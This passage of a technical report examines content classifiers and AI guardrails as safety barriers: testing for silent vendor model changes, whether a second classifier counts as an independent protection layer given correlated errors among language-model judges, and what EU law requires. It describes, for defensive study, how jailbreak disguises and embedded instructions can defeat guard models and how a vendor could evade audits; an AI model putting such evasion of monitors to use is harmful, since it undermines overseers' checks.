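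Perspective's users cannot simply copy their thresholds to a replacement, because another service's scores may follow a different scale. Before the closure, each user should run its own test messages and a sample of recent traffic through Perspective, and keep the scores to compare with the replacement's. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, but these do not show how the service scored any particular company's messages.

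### How to detect a silent change

The buyer needs a check set, a fixed collection of messages that it sends to the service on a schedule. It should contain harmful messages from every category and language, including some long ones with the harm at the end. It should also contain harmless messages that score just below the threshold, which are more informative than randomly chosen ones because neither the old model nor the new one will flag those. Harmless messages that mention ethnic or religious groups are also useful. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services, found that the services often relied on terms for such groups to predict hate speech.

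The buyer's test set should be secret and look like ordinary traffic. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes how a dishonest vendor could recognise unusual test queries and send only those to the model it claims to run. An honest vendor can also spoil the set by training on customers' messages. Buyers also face legal limits on what the set can contain. OpenAI, for instance, forbids users from submitting known images of child sexual abuse.

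Before looking for changes, the buyer should send the whole set twice on the same day. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) calls this a null test. Any difference between the two runs is noise, which the buyer must allow for in later comparisons. If the scores are identical, any later difference means something has changed.

If the scores vary, the buyer can adapt the test from the 2025 audit. It sends every message several times on each date, averages the scores for each message, and calculates

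$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\bar{a}_i^{\text{old}} - \bar{a}_i^{\text{new}}|$$

Here *n* is the number of messages, and the two averages are message *i*'s mean scores on the old and new dates. The buyer then pools the old and new scores for each message, splits them at random into two groups, and recalculates *S*. After doing this 1,000 times, the buyer counts how many of the random splits gave an *S* at least as large as the original. If fewer than 50 did, the difference is significant at the 5% level.

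This test shows that the scores have changed, but not whether the classifier is worse. To check that, the buyer compares the classifier's decisions on each labelled message before and after the vendor's change.

### An invented example

Suppose the invented community rents its classifier, and its check set contains 400 harmful messages drawn at random from past cases. The classifier misses 40 of them, or 10%. After an unannounced update, it misses 20 messages that it used to catch and catches 4 that it used to miss, which raises the miss rate on the set to 14%. If the update were equally likely to change a decision in either direction, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 4 would occur about once in 650 tests.

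The table shows the chance of detecting such an update for test sets of different sizes, if on average 5% of the messages go from caught to missed and 1% from missed to caught. The last column applies if the buyer uses new messages for each test and compares only the two miss rates. Both methods have a 5% risk of a false alarm.

| Messages per test (invented example) | Same messages each time | New messages each time |
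|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 14% |
| 200 | 56% | 23% |
| 400 | 91% | 41% |

Reusing the messages gives both versions the same test, so luck in choosing the messages cannot hide an update or be mistaken for one. For services that charge per query, *Did the Model Change?* (2021) presents a sampling method that needs up to 90% fewer queries than random sampling to estimate how a classifier's errors have shifted.

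If none of the 400 decisions changes, the buyer can be 95% confident that the update altered fewer than about 0.75% of decisions on messages of this kind. In a community with 1,000 harmful messages a day, the update could still cause up to about seven new misses a day.

### Do two endpoints serve the same model?

Some guardrails return text instead of a score. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test for such services. The buyer sends the same prompts repeatedly to two endpoints, or to one endpoint on two dates, and measures how similar the answers are. Their measure of similarity, *k*, counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same character or token. The test then estimates

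$$\text{MMD} = E[k(a,a')] + E[k(b,b')] - 2E[k(a,b)]$$

Here *a* and *a′* are two answers from the first endpoint, *b* and *b′* are two from the second, and *E* is an average over many pairs. If both endpoints serve the same model, answers from different endpoints are as similar as answers from the same endpoint, and the result is close to zero. Shuffling the answers between the endpoints shows how large a value chance alone would produce.

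With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across the cases of quantized or watermarked models. It was much weaker at detecting a switch to a 16-bit number format, which changes the output very little. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues used it on 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, and 11 differed from the weights Meta published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. All the endpoints run by Together AI passed, and the paper discloses that Liang co-founded the company.

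The test is less suited to a guardrail that answers only "safe" or "unsafe", because nearly all its answers will be the same before and after an update. For language models in general, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues get round this by using prompts for which two first words are about equally likely, since even a tiny change in the weights can determine which one the model produces. Five such prompts, each sent three times, were enough to detect most of the small changes they made to models in the laboratory, at a cost of about $2 a year for hourly checks. Messages on the border between safe and unsafe might serve the same purpose for a guardrail.

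### What a check set misses

Because a check set is fixed, it reveals changes in the model but not in the traffic. If the vendor updates the model to catch a new scam, the set will show whatever the update broke, but not that the model now catches the scam. A buyer who judged updates by the check set alone would therefore refuse some good ones, so the buyer also needs to test updates on recent messages.

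A daily check can also miss a change that is present only some of the time. A fault that affects 16% of requests will spoil only about 16% of the replies in the check, and a vendor that switches to a smaller model at busy times will pass a check sent at four in the morning. The buyer should spread the messages over the day. Some vendors also store replies to repeated messages, so the buyer could receive the old model's reply after the model has changed. To guard against this, the buyer can score part of the set once and not send it again until it suspects a change.

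Changing a model's settings can matter too. Kaplan fine-tuned a small model on a mixture of good and subtly harmful advice. With step-by-step reasoning on, its answers hardly changed until 90% of the advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, they grew steadily worse as the harmful share increased. If guardrails behave the same way, a vendor that shortens the reasoning to save money could expose a weakness that earlier checks missed.

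### What to ask for, and what it costs

Where a vendor offers dated versions, the easiest protection is to pin one. But a pinned model can become outdated, as happened with the jailbreak detector that Piet and colleagues left unchanged. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) still gives test results from the model's release in September 2024, and notes that they do not cover more recent datasets. A buyer who pins a version therefore has to keep measuring its miss rate on new messages and decide when to switch to a newer one.

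Keeping the old model can also mean missing improvements. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) describes the new model as more accurate than its predecessor, especially outside English. A buyer who kept the old model until OpenAI retired it would have gone without that improvement for 13 months.

Advance notice is most useful if the old and new versions run side by side for a while, so that the buyer can compare them on the same messages. The notice period should be longer than the buyer needs for re-testing, and much longer if the vendor is retiring the model, because the buyer may have to find another supplier. But a strict notice clause would delay urgent fixes for new jailbreaks. The contract could let the vendor release such fixes immediately if it tells the buyer the same day and keeps the old version available.

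A change log should cover thresholds, preprocessing and number formats as well as weights. Keeping one takes the vendor little effort, but somebody at the buyer has to read it. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends rerunning a fixed set after any change of provider, version or numerical precision, and pausing or rolling back if reliability drops materially. Buyers can't always get such terms. Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service are free, so their users have little to bargain with.

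A buyer can host its own copy of an open-weight guardrail. The copy changes only when the buyer changes it, and no vendor can retire it. But the buyer has to pay for the hardware and engineers, and do the retraining a vendor would otherwise do. Renting the same model from a hosting company does not give this protection, as the audits by Gao and by Chauvin show.

A second supplier helps most when the first one fails or closes. It needs its own thresholds, and it needs testing before it is needed and regularly afterwards, which adds labelling work and raises costs. It may also share the first supplier's weaknesses. For example, Detoxify, an open alternative to Perspective, was trained on data that Jigsaw released. Detoxify also covers fewer languages, seven compared with Perspective's 18.

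The invented community could reasonably use the dated version for live decisions and run the alias in the background on a sample of traffic. When their outputs begin to differ, the vendor has probably updated the model behind the alias, and the barrier owner can test the update before switching. A self-hosted guardrail, already tested at its own threshold, could take over if the vendor withdrew the service.

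## Can a learned classifier count as an independent protection layer?

A company that adds a second classifier would like to multiply the two miss rates. If each classifier misses 10% of harmful messages, and the misses are independent, the pair misses only 1%. Chemical engineers multiply failure probabilities this way in layer of protection analysis (LOPA), but only for safeguards that meet strict criteria.

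### How layer of protection analysis works

Process companies developed LOPA in the 1990s, and the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an American industry body, published a book on it in 2001. CCPS describes it as a simplified method with conservative rules and order-of-magnitude estimates. The analyst chooses one accident scenario, estimates how often its initiating event occurs, and identifies the safeguards that qualify as independent protection layers (IPLs). The accident frequency is then

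$$f_{\text{accident}} = f_{\text{initiating event}} \times \text{PFD}_1 \times \text{PFD}_2 \times \dots$$

In an invented example, a reactor's cooling fails once every 10 years. An operator who hears the alarm fails to stop the reaction 1 time in 10, and the relief valve fails 1 time in 100. The reactor explodes about 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years. If the company tolerates at most one explosion in 100,000 years, it needs another layer with a PFD of 0.1 or less.

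The smallest credit an analyst usually gives is a PFD of 0.1, a tenfold reduction in risk. A safeguard that stops 80% of accidents reduces the risk fivefold, which is useful but too little to receive credit when analysts count in powers of ten.

CCPS defines an IPL as a device, system or action that can stop the scenario independently of the initiating event and the other layers. *Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA*, a guidance note from the safety consultancy Primatech, points out that a safeguard may be an IPL in one scenario and not in another. For a content classifier, people who send harmful messages without thinking about the filter belong in a different scenario from people who look for a way past it.

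### Testing a classifier against the criteria

CCPS lists seven core attributes of an IPL. The table applies six of them to a content classifier, using Primatech's explanations. The seventh, independence, needs a longer discussion.

| Attribute | Requirement | Does a content classifier meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Works in real conditions and in time, even if other layers have failed | Yes, if it holds messages before delivery, but only in languages and formats the owner has tested |
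| Integrity | Achieves the claimed PFD | Yes, if tests show that the barrier misses less than 10% |
| Reliability | Keeps working to its specification for a stated period | Only for a short period, because traffic changes |
| Auditability | Allows periodic checks of its performance | Yes for common harms, but hardly for those too rare to sample |
| Access security | Has protection against accidental and unauthorised changes | Yes for a self-hosted model with locked settings, with one exception below |
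| Management of change | Changes only after review and approval | Yes if the owner controls the version, no if the vendor can replace it silently |

A classifier could meet the invented standard in the second section and still lack the integrity to earn credit as a protection layer. The standard allows miss rates of 10% for grooming, 15% for threats and 20% for fraud. A classifier at these limits reduces the risk about sevenfold for threats and fivefold for fraud, so it earns no credit for either category. The grooming limit is also slightly too high, because the standard lets 0.5% of messages go unscreened, which brings the overall miss rate to 10.5%. A tenfold credit would require a limit of about 9.5%, and the upper end of the confidence interval would have to stay below that limit until the next test.

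Reviewers who check the classifier's flags don't add a second layer. They are part of the same one, because they never see the messages that the classifier misses. If the classifier misses 10% of harmful messages and the reviewers wrongly release 5% of those it flags, the barrier lets through

$$1 - 0.90 \times 0.95 = 14.5\%$$

and loses its tenfold credit. Reviewers could form a separate layer only by examining messages that reach them some other way, for example through user reports.

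Guardrails built on language models are the exception on access security. Unlike the gas that a detector measures, a message can contain instructions to the model that screens it. Anyone who can send a message may therefore be able to interfere with the guardrail, even if its settings are locked.

An experiment shows how easily management of change can fail. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) requested Claude Opus 5 as the judge for 112 batches of test cases, but an older version, Claude Opus 4.8, judged 50 of them. In 36 of those 50 batches, the only sign of the substitution was a field recording which model had answered. A buyer who didn't log that field would have attributed Opus 4.8's results to Opus 5.

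### Shared causes and the beta factor

A layer isn't independent if the event that starts the accident can also disable the layer. Primatech gives the example of an operator's error that only the same operator can correct. Two layers aren't independent of each other if one cause can defeat both. In that case Primatech advises crediting only one of them, and suggests the one with the higher PFD to be conservative.

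Engineers often estimate the effect of shared causes with a beta factor, β, the fraction of a layer's failures that come from a cause that also defeats the other layer. If each layer has a PFD of *q*, then

$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx \beta q + \left[(1-\beta)q\right]^2$$

The first term covers failures with a shared cause, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. With *q* = 10% and β = 30%, the first term is 3% and the second is 0.07², or about 0.5%, so both layers fail together about 3.5% of the time, compared with 1% if their failures were independent.

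| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Both layers miss | Risk reduction from the second layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 10-fold |
| 10% | 1.8% | 5.5-fold |
| 30% | 3.5% | 2.9-fold |
| 50% | 5.3% | 1.9-fold |
| 100% | 10% | None |

Even a 10% overlap removes almost half the second layer's value, and adding more layers doesn't solve the problem. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares a single AI safety technique that fails 1% of the time with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten are independent, they all fail together once in ten billion cases. But if 30% of their failures have a cause that defeats all ten, they fail together about 3% of the time, three times as often as the single technique.

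Improving the layers may not help much either. If engineers halve both miss rates from 10% to 5% but fix only failures the layers don't share, the 3% common-cause miss rate remains, and the joint miss rate falls only from 3.5% to 3.0%.

*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), a paper on lessons from the underground experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, also warns that a small common cause can dominate the joint failure probability. It recommends layers that measure different physical quantities or use different technologies, signal paths or power sources. For classifiers, the question is which differences would similarly reduce the risk of shared failures.

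### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Yang measured the overlap directly on 560 harmful actions that an AI agent might attempt, such as deleting a production database. The safeguards were a set of 174 fixed text-matching rules and several language models acting as judges.

| Pair of safeguards | Each misses | Predicted joint miss rate if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Claude models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
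| Rules and one Claude model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The result for the two Claude models corresponds to a β of about 46% in the beta-factor model. Judges from different vendors overlapped about as much as judges from the same vendor. But the rules and the model came close to the prediction for independent layers.

Yang does not claim that the rules and the model are independent, because there was too little data to establish it. The joint miss rate is based on only seven misses, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 2.6%. The rules also missed 52.9% of harmful actions in areas they did not target, such as cloud accounts and software supply chains. Even a fully independent layer with that miss rate would only cut the risk by about half. On a set of risky commands collected by another team, the overlap between the rules' failures and the models' failures was about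 midway between complete overlap and the level expected if they were independent.

A layer's own miss rate is a poor measure of how much protection it adds to the other layers. When Yang extended the rules to cover cloud services, the rules' miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1% (counting referrals to a human as misses), but they caught no more of the cases that any combination of three judges had let through.

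Other studies find similar overlap on different tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that as models become more capable, their mistakes become more similar.

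The 60% figure measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so it is not a beta factor. Two classifiers that let the same harmful message through have made the same mistake by definition, and a barrier's owner needs to know how often both are wrong.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses the overlap as a number of independent votes. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of φ, their votes are worth

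$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\varphi}$$

Nine models from seven families had an average correlation of 0.39, so they were worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more models could never raise the total above 2.6. The models had to decide how two sentences were logically related, and people disagree on many of the items, so the result may apply better to borderline messages than to obvious threats. It also concerns majority votes, while a cautious owner could block a message when any one model flags it.

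### Why separate training isn't enough

Two classifiers can fail together without sharing any data, simply because some messages are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee showed this for conventional software, where independently written versions of a program tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. If *p*(*x*) is the chance that a newly developed classifier misses harmful message *x*, two separately developed classifiers both miss a random harmful message with probability

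$$E[p(x)^2] = E[p(x)]^2 + \text{Var}[p(x)]$$

The first term is the usual product of the miss rates, and the second is the penalty for uneven difficulty. In a hypothetical example, 80% of harmful messages are easy and 20% are hard, and each classifier misses 2.5% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones. Each classifier then misses 10% overall, and 3.25% of harmful messages get past both. That is close to the result for a β of 30%, even though the classifiers' developers shared no code or training data.

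Yang tried to separate difficulty from other causes and found that it explained between 32% and 62% of the excess joint misses among language models, depending on the method of calculation. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) likewise found that seven layered safeguards did not fail independently and that uneven difficulty explained much of the overlap in their failures.

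### A model guarding its own relative

John McDermid and colleagues at the University of York argue that when a model guards another from the same family, both may fail from the same cause. Related models often share training data and ways of representing text, so a disguise that gets the guarded model to answer a harmful request may also cause the guard to classify the request as harmless. In LOPA terms, the jailbreak is then both the initiating event and the cause of the layer's failure, so the guard does not qualify as an independent protection layer for that scenario.

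The usual reply is that different training, inputs or internal signals can reduce the overlap. For training, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges trained from the same base model with different random seeds, and an average of 0.24 between different models. Using a different base model therefore reduces the correlation but does not eliminate it.

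Choosing a second model from a different family does not ensure that it will make different errors. In the fact-checking experiments of *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), an auditor from Google's Gemma family shared at least as many errors with a judge from Alibaba's Qwen family as other Qwen models did. A second stage added most when its errors differed most from those of the judge it replaced, regardless of family. McDermid and colleagues' warning is therefore sound, but a company that follows it only by buying from another vendor may gain little. The company has to measure how much the models' errors overlap.

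Giving layers different inputs can help if one layer never sees the text that disguises a harmful request. A role-play story in the prompt can't mislead a classifier that reads only the model's answer. But that classifier may misclassify an answer that makes sense only with the prompt, and attackers exploited this separation of prompt and answer in Anthropic's older classifiers.

Protection layers that receive the same input share its faults. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulated a group of three AI reviewers that failed on an unsafe task only if at least two reviewers were wrong. The group failed on 0.4% of these tasks under normal conditions and on 99.6% when all three reviewers received the same faulty observation. Similarly, if a content filter's preprocessing step cut off the end of every message, none of the classifiers after it could detect harmful text there, however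 different they were.

A guard that monitors a model's internal activity, as Anthropic's production system does, has information that the text alone doesn't contain. It may detect that the model is working on a forbidden subject even when the wording looks harmless. But the guard still depends on the model. If the model doesn't recognise a coded request as dangerous, its internal activity may not reveal the danger, and an update to the model can change the signals that the guard was trained to detect.

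### What the functional safety standards allow

IEC 61508, the basic standard for electronic safety systems, distinguishes random hardware failures from systematic ones. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report usually called TR 5469, quotes the standard's definition of a systematic failure as one with a deterministic link to a cause that people can remove only by changing the design, the procedures or something similar. A fixed classifier's misses are systematic in this sense (see the first section).

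Engineers calculate a probability for random failures, but the standard controls systematic failures mainly through development methods, such as precise specifications and code reviews. Developers can measure a classifier's failure rate, which the standard does not require, but they can't fully specify a threat or trace a decision through millions of learned weights.

According to Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, the current edition of IEC 61508-3, from 2010, does not recommend AI above safety integrity level (SIL) 1, the lowest level, and makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. The standard's entry covers AI used to correct faults, so whether it applies to a content classifier is a matter of interpretation.

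TR 5469 observes that mature safety standards do not cover AI and that some forbid it. It sorts AI technology into three classes:

- **Class I:** engineers can develop and check the technology under existing safety standards.
- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but additional methods can show that the technology has the necessary properties.
- **Class III:** nobody has identified methods that would show this.

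TR 5469 also grades how directly the AI affects safety, and a classifier that blocks messages automatically is at the most demanding level. A neural network content classifier is probably in class II at best, and class III may be more accurate if attackers adapt. TR 5469 also warns that continuous learning undermines verification, since the system's behaviour drifts from what engineers tested.

The requirements for class II are unfinished. A draft of the third edition of IEC 61508, which BSI, the British standards body, opened for comment, covers class II only in combination with a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Part 1 of that specification will contain the requirements. *Artificial intelligence*, a page from DIN, the German standards body, lists Part 1 as a project that began in February 2025. Part 3, which will give examples of application, was a committee draft when its comment period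 closed on 11 April 2026, according to the project page for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition of IEC 61508.

Companies have advice but no agreed test yet. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) concludes that perception systems built with machine learning will never be perfect and that system designers must allow for this. Detectors meant to recognise unfamiliar inputs are also imperfect. Since formal methods don't scale to large neural networks, engineers have to rely on testing.

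The Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a British professional body, takes a similar view in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024). The IET says companies need alternative safety arguments because AI methods differ so much from those in conventional standards, and it recommends precaution where there is uncertainty and the consequences could be severe. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) calls it an open question how engineers can verify learned components in safety-critical systems at all.

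### How much credit to give

The case for partial credit is that an imperfect layer can still prevent many accidents. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) describes a hypothetical researcher who spots 80% of hazards and an AI assistant that spots 70%. If their errors are independent, together they miss only 6%, compared with 20% for the researcher alone. But if the assistant misses every hazard that the researcher misses, the joint miss rate stays at 20%. Partial credit therefore requires measuring how much their misses overlap, as well as each one's miss rate.

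Suppose the invented community receives 40 grooming messages a day and uses two classifiers that each miss 10% of them, with their misses overlapping as much as those of Yang's two Claude models. About two messages a day would get past both. Multiplying the miss rates would give 0.4 a day, a fifth of the true number. Primatech's rule of crediting only one layer would give four, which is double the true number but errs on the safe side.

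Giving a classifier no credit is easier to defend under the current standards, and it prevents a company from removing a proven safeguard because the classifier seems to make it unnecessary. But a measure that receives no credit easily ends up without an owner or a test budget. Content moderation also has few alternatives to classifiers, since no valve or fixed rule can recognise most threats. An analysis that ignored classifiers would greatly overstate the harm that reaches users.

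A third position is to credit a classifier only when a conventional safeguard is also in place. TR 5469 covers the use of non-AI safety functions to protect AI-controlled equipment. For an AI agent, the conventional safeguard could be a permission system that requires a person's approval before the agent deletes a database. For the invented community, it could be the rule that holds every first message from an adult to a child. The company could count the classifier's contribution in its estimate of everyday harm, but the worst outcome would have to remain tolerable with the classifier switched off.

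These positions suit different scenarios. For senders who make no effort to evade the filter, a classifier that meets the six requirements in the table can receive credit for a tenfold risk reduction, provided that it shares no cause of failure with the initiating event or another credited layer. The credit should cover only the categories and languages that tests support, and it should expire on the date of the next test. Against attackers who search for gaps, the classifier should get no fixed credit, because one reusable gap can push its miss rate close to 100%. If a single miss could be catastrophic, as with instructions for a biological weapon, the classifier should get credit only behind a conventional safeguard.

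A second learned classifier should get no separate credit until the owner has run both classifiers on the same harmful messages and counted the messages that both missed. The owner can then credit the pair as one layer. Yang's rules and Claude model have a joint miss rate of at most about 2.6%, so the pair would get a tenfold credit. A hundredfold credit would require a joint miss rate below 1%. The owner could show that with 95% confidence if the pair missed no more than four messages in a random sample of 1,000 harmful ones.

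## What do the EU AI Act and the Digital Services Act require?

Two European Union laws apply to classifiers that act as safeguards. The AI Act of 2024 treats AI systems as products and places its heaviest duties on those it classes as high-risk. The Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 regulates online services, including how they moderate content. Neither law sets a maximum miss rate for classifiers or a fixed interval for testing them, although both require companies to produce evidence of performance.

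### Which classifiers are high-risk

*High-risk AI systems*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes two ways an AI system can be high-risk under the AI Act. It may be a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, if those laws require an outside body to assess the product before sale. Or its provider may intend it for a listed purpose in one of eight sensitive areas, such as biometrics, critical infrastructure or education. The list includes software that watches students for cheating in exams, but not software that moderates posts or screens a chatbot's answers, so most moderation classifiers and guardrails are not high-risk.

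A guardrail can be a safety component without being high-risk. The current definition, in *Article 3* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers any component of a product or AI system meant to "prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety". A filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to build a bomb arguably fits. But an ordinary chatbot is neither critical infrastructure nor a product under the safety laws listed in the Act, so classifying the filter as a safety component has no consequences. The same filter in a talking toy could be high-risk, because toy safety law is on the list.

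The Austrian regulator RTR explains that, for critical infrastructure, the high-risk category covers safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives examples from draft guidelines. A system that controls fire alarms in a data centre is high-risk, and so is an AI pressure sensor in a drinking water network. A robot that patrols a heating plant is not high-risk, because it can detect problems but not act on them. A system that warns grid operators of a coming outage is not high-risk either, partly because it is one precaution among several.

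This differs from barrier management, in which PSA's security camera needs performance requirements even though it only detects intruders. The Commission's distinction is also hard to apply. An anomaly detector for electricity grids is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as shutdown, but not if it finds anomalies for an operator to check, and one detector could easily do both.

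### When the duties begin

In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The table shows the dates most relevant to classifiers.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 |
| Ban on certain image, video and audio generators without adequate safeguards | 2 December 2026 |
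| High-risk systems in the eight listed areas | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The main reason for the delay was missing technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and were still developing the rest. Raposo, a legal scholar, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the Omnibus made mostly cosmetic changes and only gave the EU more time.

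Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption suits equipment with a stable design better than a classifier that needs regular retraining. The Omnibus does not specify whether retraining counts as a significant change. If it does, a provider could avoid the duties by not retraining an old model, even as its miss rate rises.

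### A safeguard requirement for image generators

The new ban covers AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It also covers general image generators if such output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably.

The Omnibus lists content classifiers and prompt guardrails among the possible safeguards. Adequate safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. They must also account for foreseeable misuse, including attempts to get around them that need no significant technical modification. When someone gets around them, the provider must take reasonable corrective action.

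This is the closest either law comes to a performance standard for a guardrail. It defines a function, requires evidence, covers attacks and requires action after a failure, but it sets no number for "sufficiently reduce". Suppose, as an invented example, that a filter blocks 99% of forbidden requests in a test, and then someone finds a phrase that gets every request through. The 99% would then be a weak defence, because the phrase makes the forbidden output reproducible. A provider would therefore want to show how much effort attackers needed and how quickly it repaired the filter, as well as the miss rate.

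Testing such a filter raises a legal problem because a successful attack produces illegal material. The Omnibus recognises red teaming to check compliance as legitimate, but for child sexual abuse material this applies only if national law provides a defence. A company with testers in several countries may need to check whether each country's law provides one.

### The safeguards of general-purpose models

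Article 55 of the AI Act applies to providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as having systemic risk. These providers must assess and reduce systemic risks, protect their models against theft and tampering, and evaluate them, including by adversarial testing. They must also report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The law firm Latham & Watkins compares this reporting duty with the one for high-risk systems.

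These duties concern the model and its risks, and a guardrail is one way to reduce those risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary compliance guide published in July 2025, lists input and output filtering as an example of a safety measure. Under the Code, signatories should generally update the safety reports on their most capable models at least every six months. This interval applies to the review of the whole safety case, and each company decides how often to test each filter.

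The Commission presents the Code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards. According to the European Parliament timeline, however, a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law, but following the Code gives no such presumption. As of October 2026 the Commission had not yet asked for standards on general-purpose models.

### Declared accuracy

More detailed rules apply to high-risk classifiers. Most of the duties belong to the provider, the company that develops the system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A company that builds a classifier for its own use is also a provider.

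*Article 15* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's online edition, requires the system to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout its life. The provider must declare the accuracy level and metrics in the instructions for use. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backup and fail-safe plans. Where appropriate, it must have safeguards against poisoned training data and inputs designed to fool the model.

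The article sets no limit like the 10% in the invented standard. *Recital 74*, in the same edition, ties the appropriate level to the system's purpose and the state of the art. Fraunhofer FOKUS's compliance checklist, *Article 15*, accordingly treats whether an accuracy threshold is suitable as a judgement that depends on context, unlike items that an assessor can answer with yes or no.

The choice of metric matters as much as the declared level. In the first section's example, a provider could declare 99.0% accuracy without revealing that the classifier misses a tenth of all harmful items. The article leaves measurement methods to benchmarks that the Commission is supposed to encourage. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in both this article and Article 55.

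A declared miss rate would still help buyers, who could compare it with their own measurements. When a company builds a high-risk system around another company's model, Article 25 of the Act, as amended by the Omnibus, requires the two to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance the builder needs to comply. Advance notice of model updates would be an obvious term to include. The requirement for an agreement does not cover free open-source components other than general-purpose models.

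### Logs and monitoring after release

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, so that people can later identify risky situations and monitor how the system works. Providers and users must generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months. For a classifier, good logs would show the score, threshold and model version for each decision, and any traffic that went unscreened. Logs alone can't show which items the classifier missed, because a missed item and a correctly passed one leave the same entry.

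*Article 72* goes further by requiring the provider to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" data on performance throughout the system's life, in enough detail to evaluate whether the system still complies. Since compliance includes appropriate accuracy, this implies that the provider must find out how often the classifier is wrong in use rather than wait for complaints. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems, which could reveal shared failures.

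The provider writes the monitoring plan and chooses how often to test. The Commission must publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties begin. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to make a template binding, on the grounds that providers need flexibility to fit monitoring to their organisation. This flexibility is useful because a classifier facing attackers needs more frequent tests than one reading pressure gauges, but it also allows a plan with long intervals between tests and old test data.

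### Incidents and breaches

*Article 73* requires providers to report serious incidents to the national authorities, or in some cases to the AI Office. An incident is serious if the system directly or indirectly causes death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a likely causal link, and no later than the deadline in the table.

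| Incident | Latest report after the company becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. During the investigation, it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. A team that retrains a classifier within hours of a failure should therefore first save the old model, threshold and preprocessing. The Commission published draft guidance and a reporting form for these incidents in *AI Act* (2025).

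Under the offshore rules, an Australian operator must report a safety control that can't meet its performance standard, even if nothing has leaked or burned. Suppose a classifier monitoring a water network misses 5% of dangerous pressure drops in January and 15% in June, but none of the missed drops causes harm. There would be no serious incident to report under Article 73 of the AI Act.

Article 20 partly fills this gap. A provider with reason to think its system doesn't comply must immediately correct, withdraw or disable it, and must inform the authorities if it presents a risk. But whether 15% is a breach depends on what level was "appropriate". The provider could judge that more easily if it had set a limit in advance.

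### Changes and outside assessment

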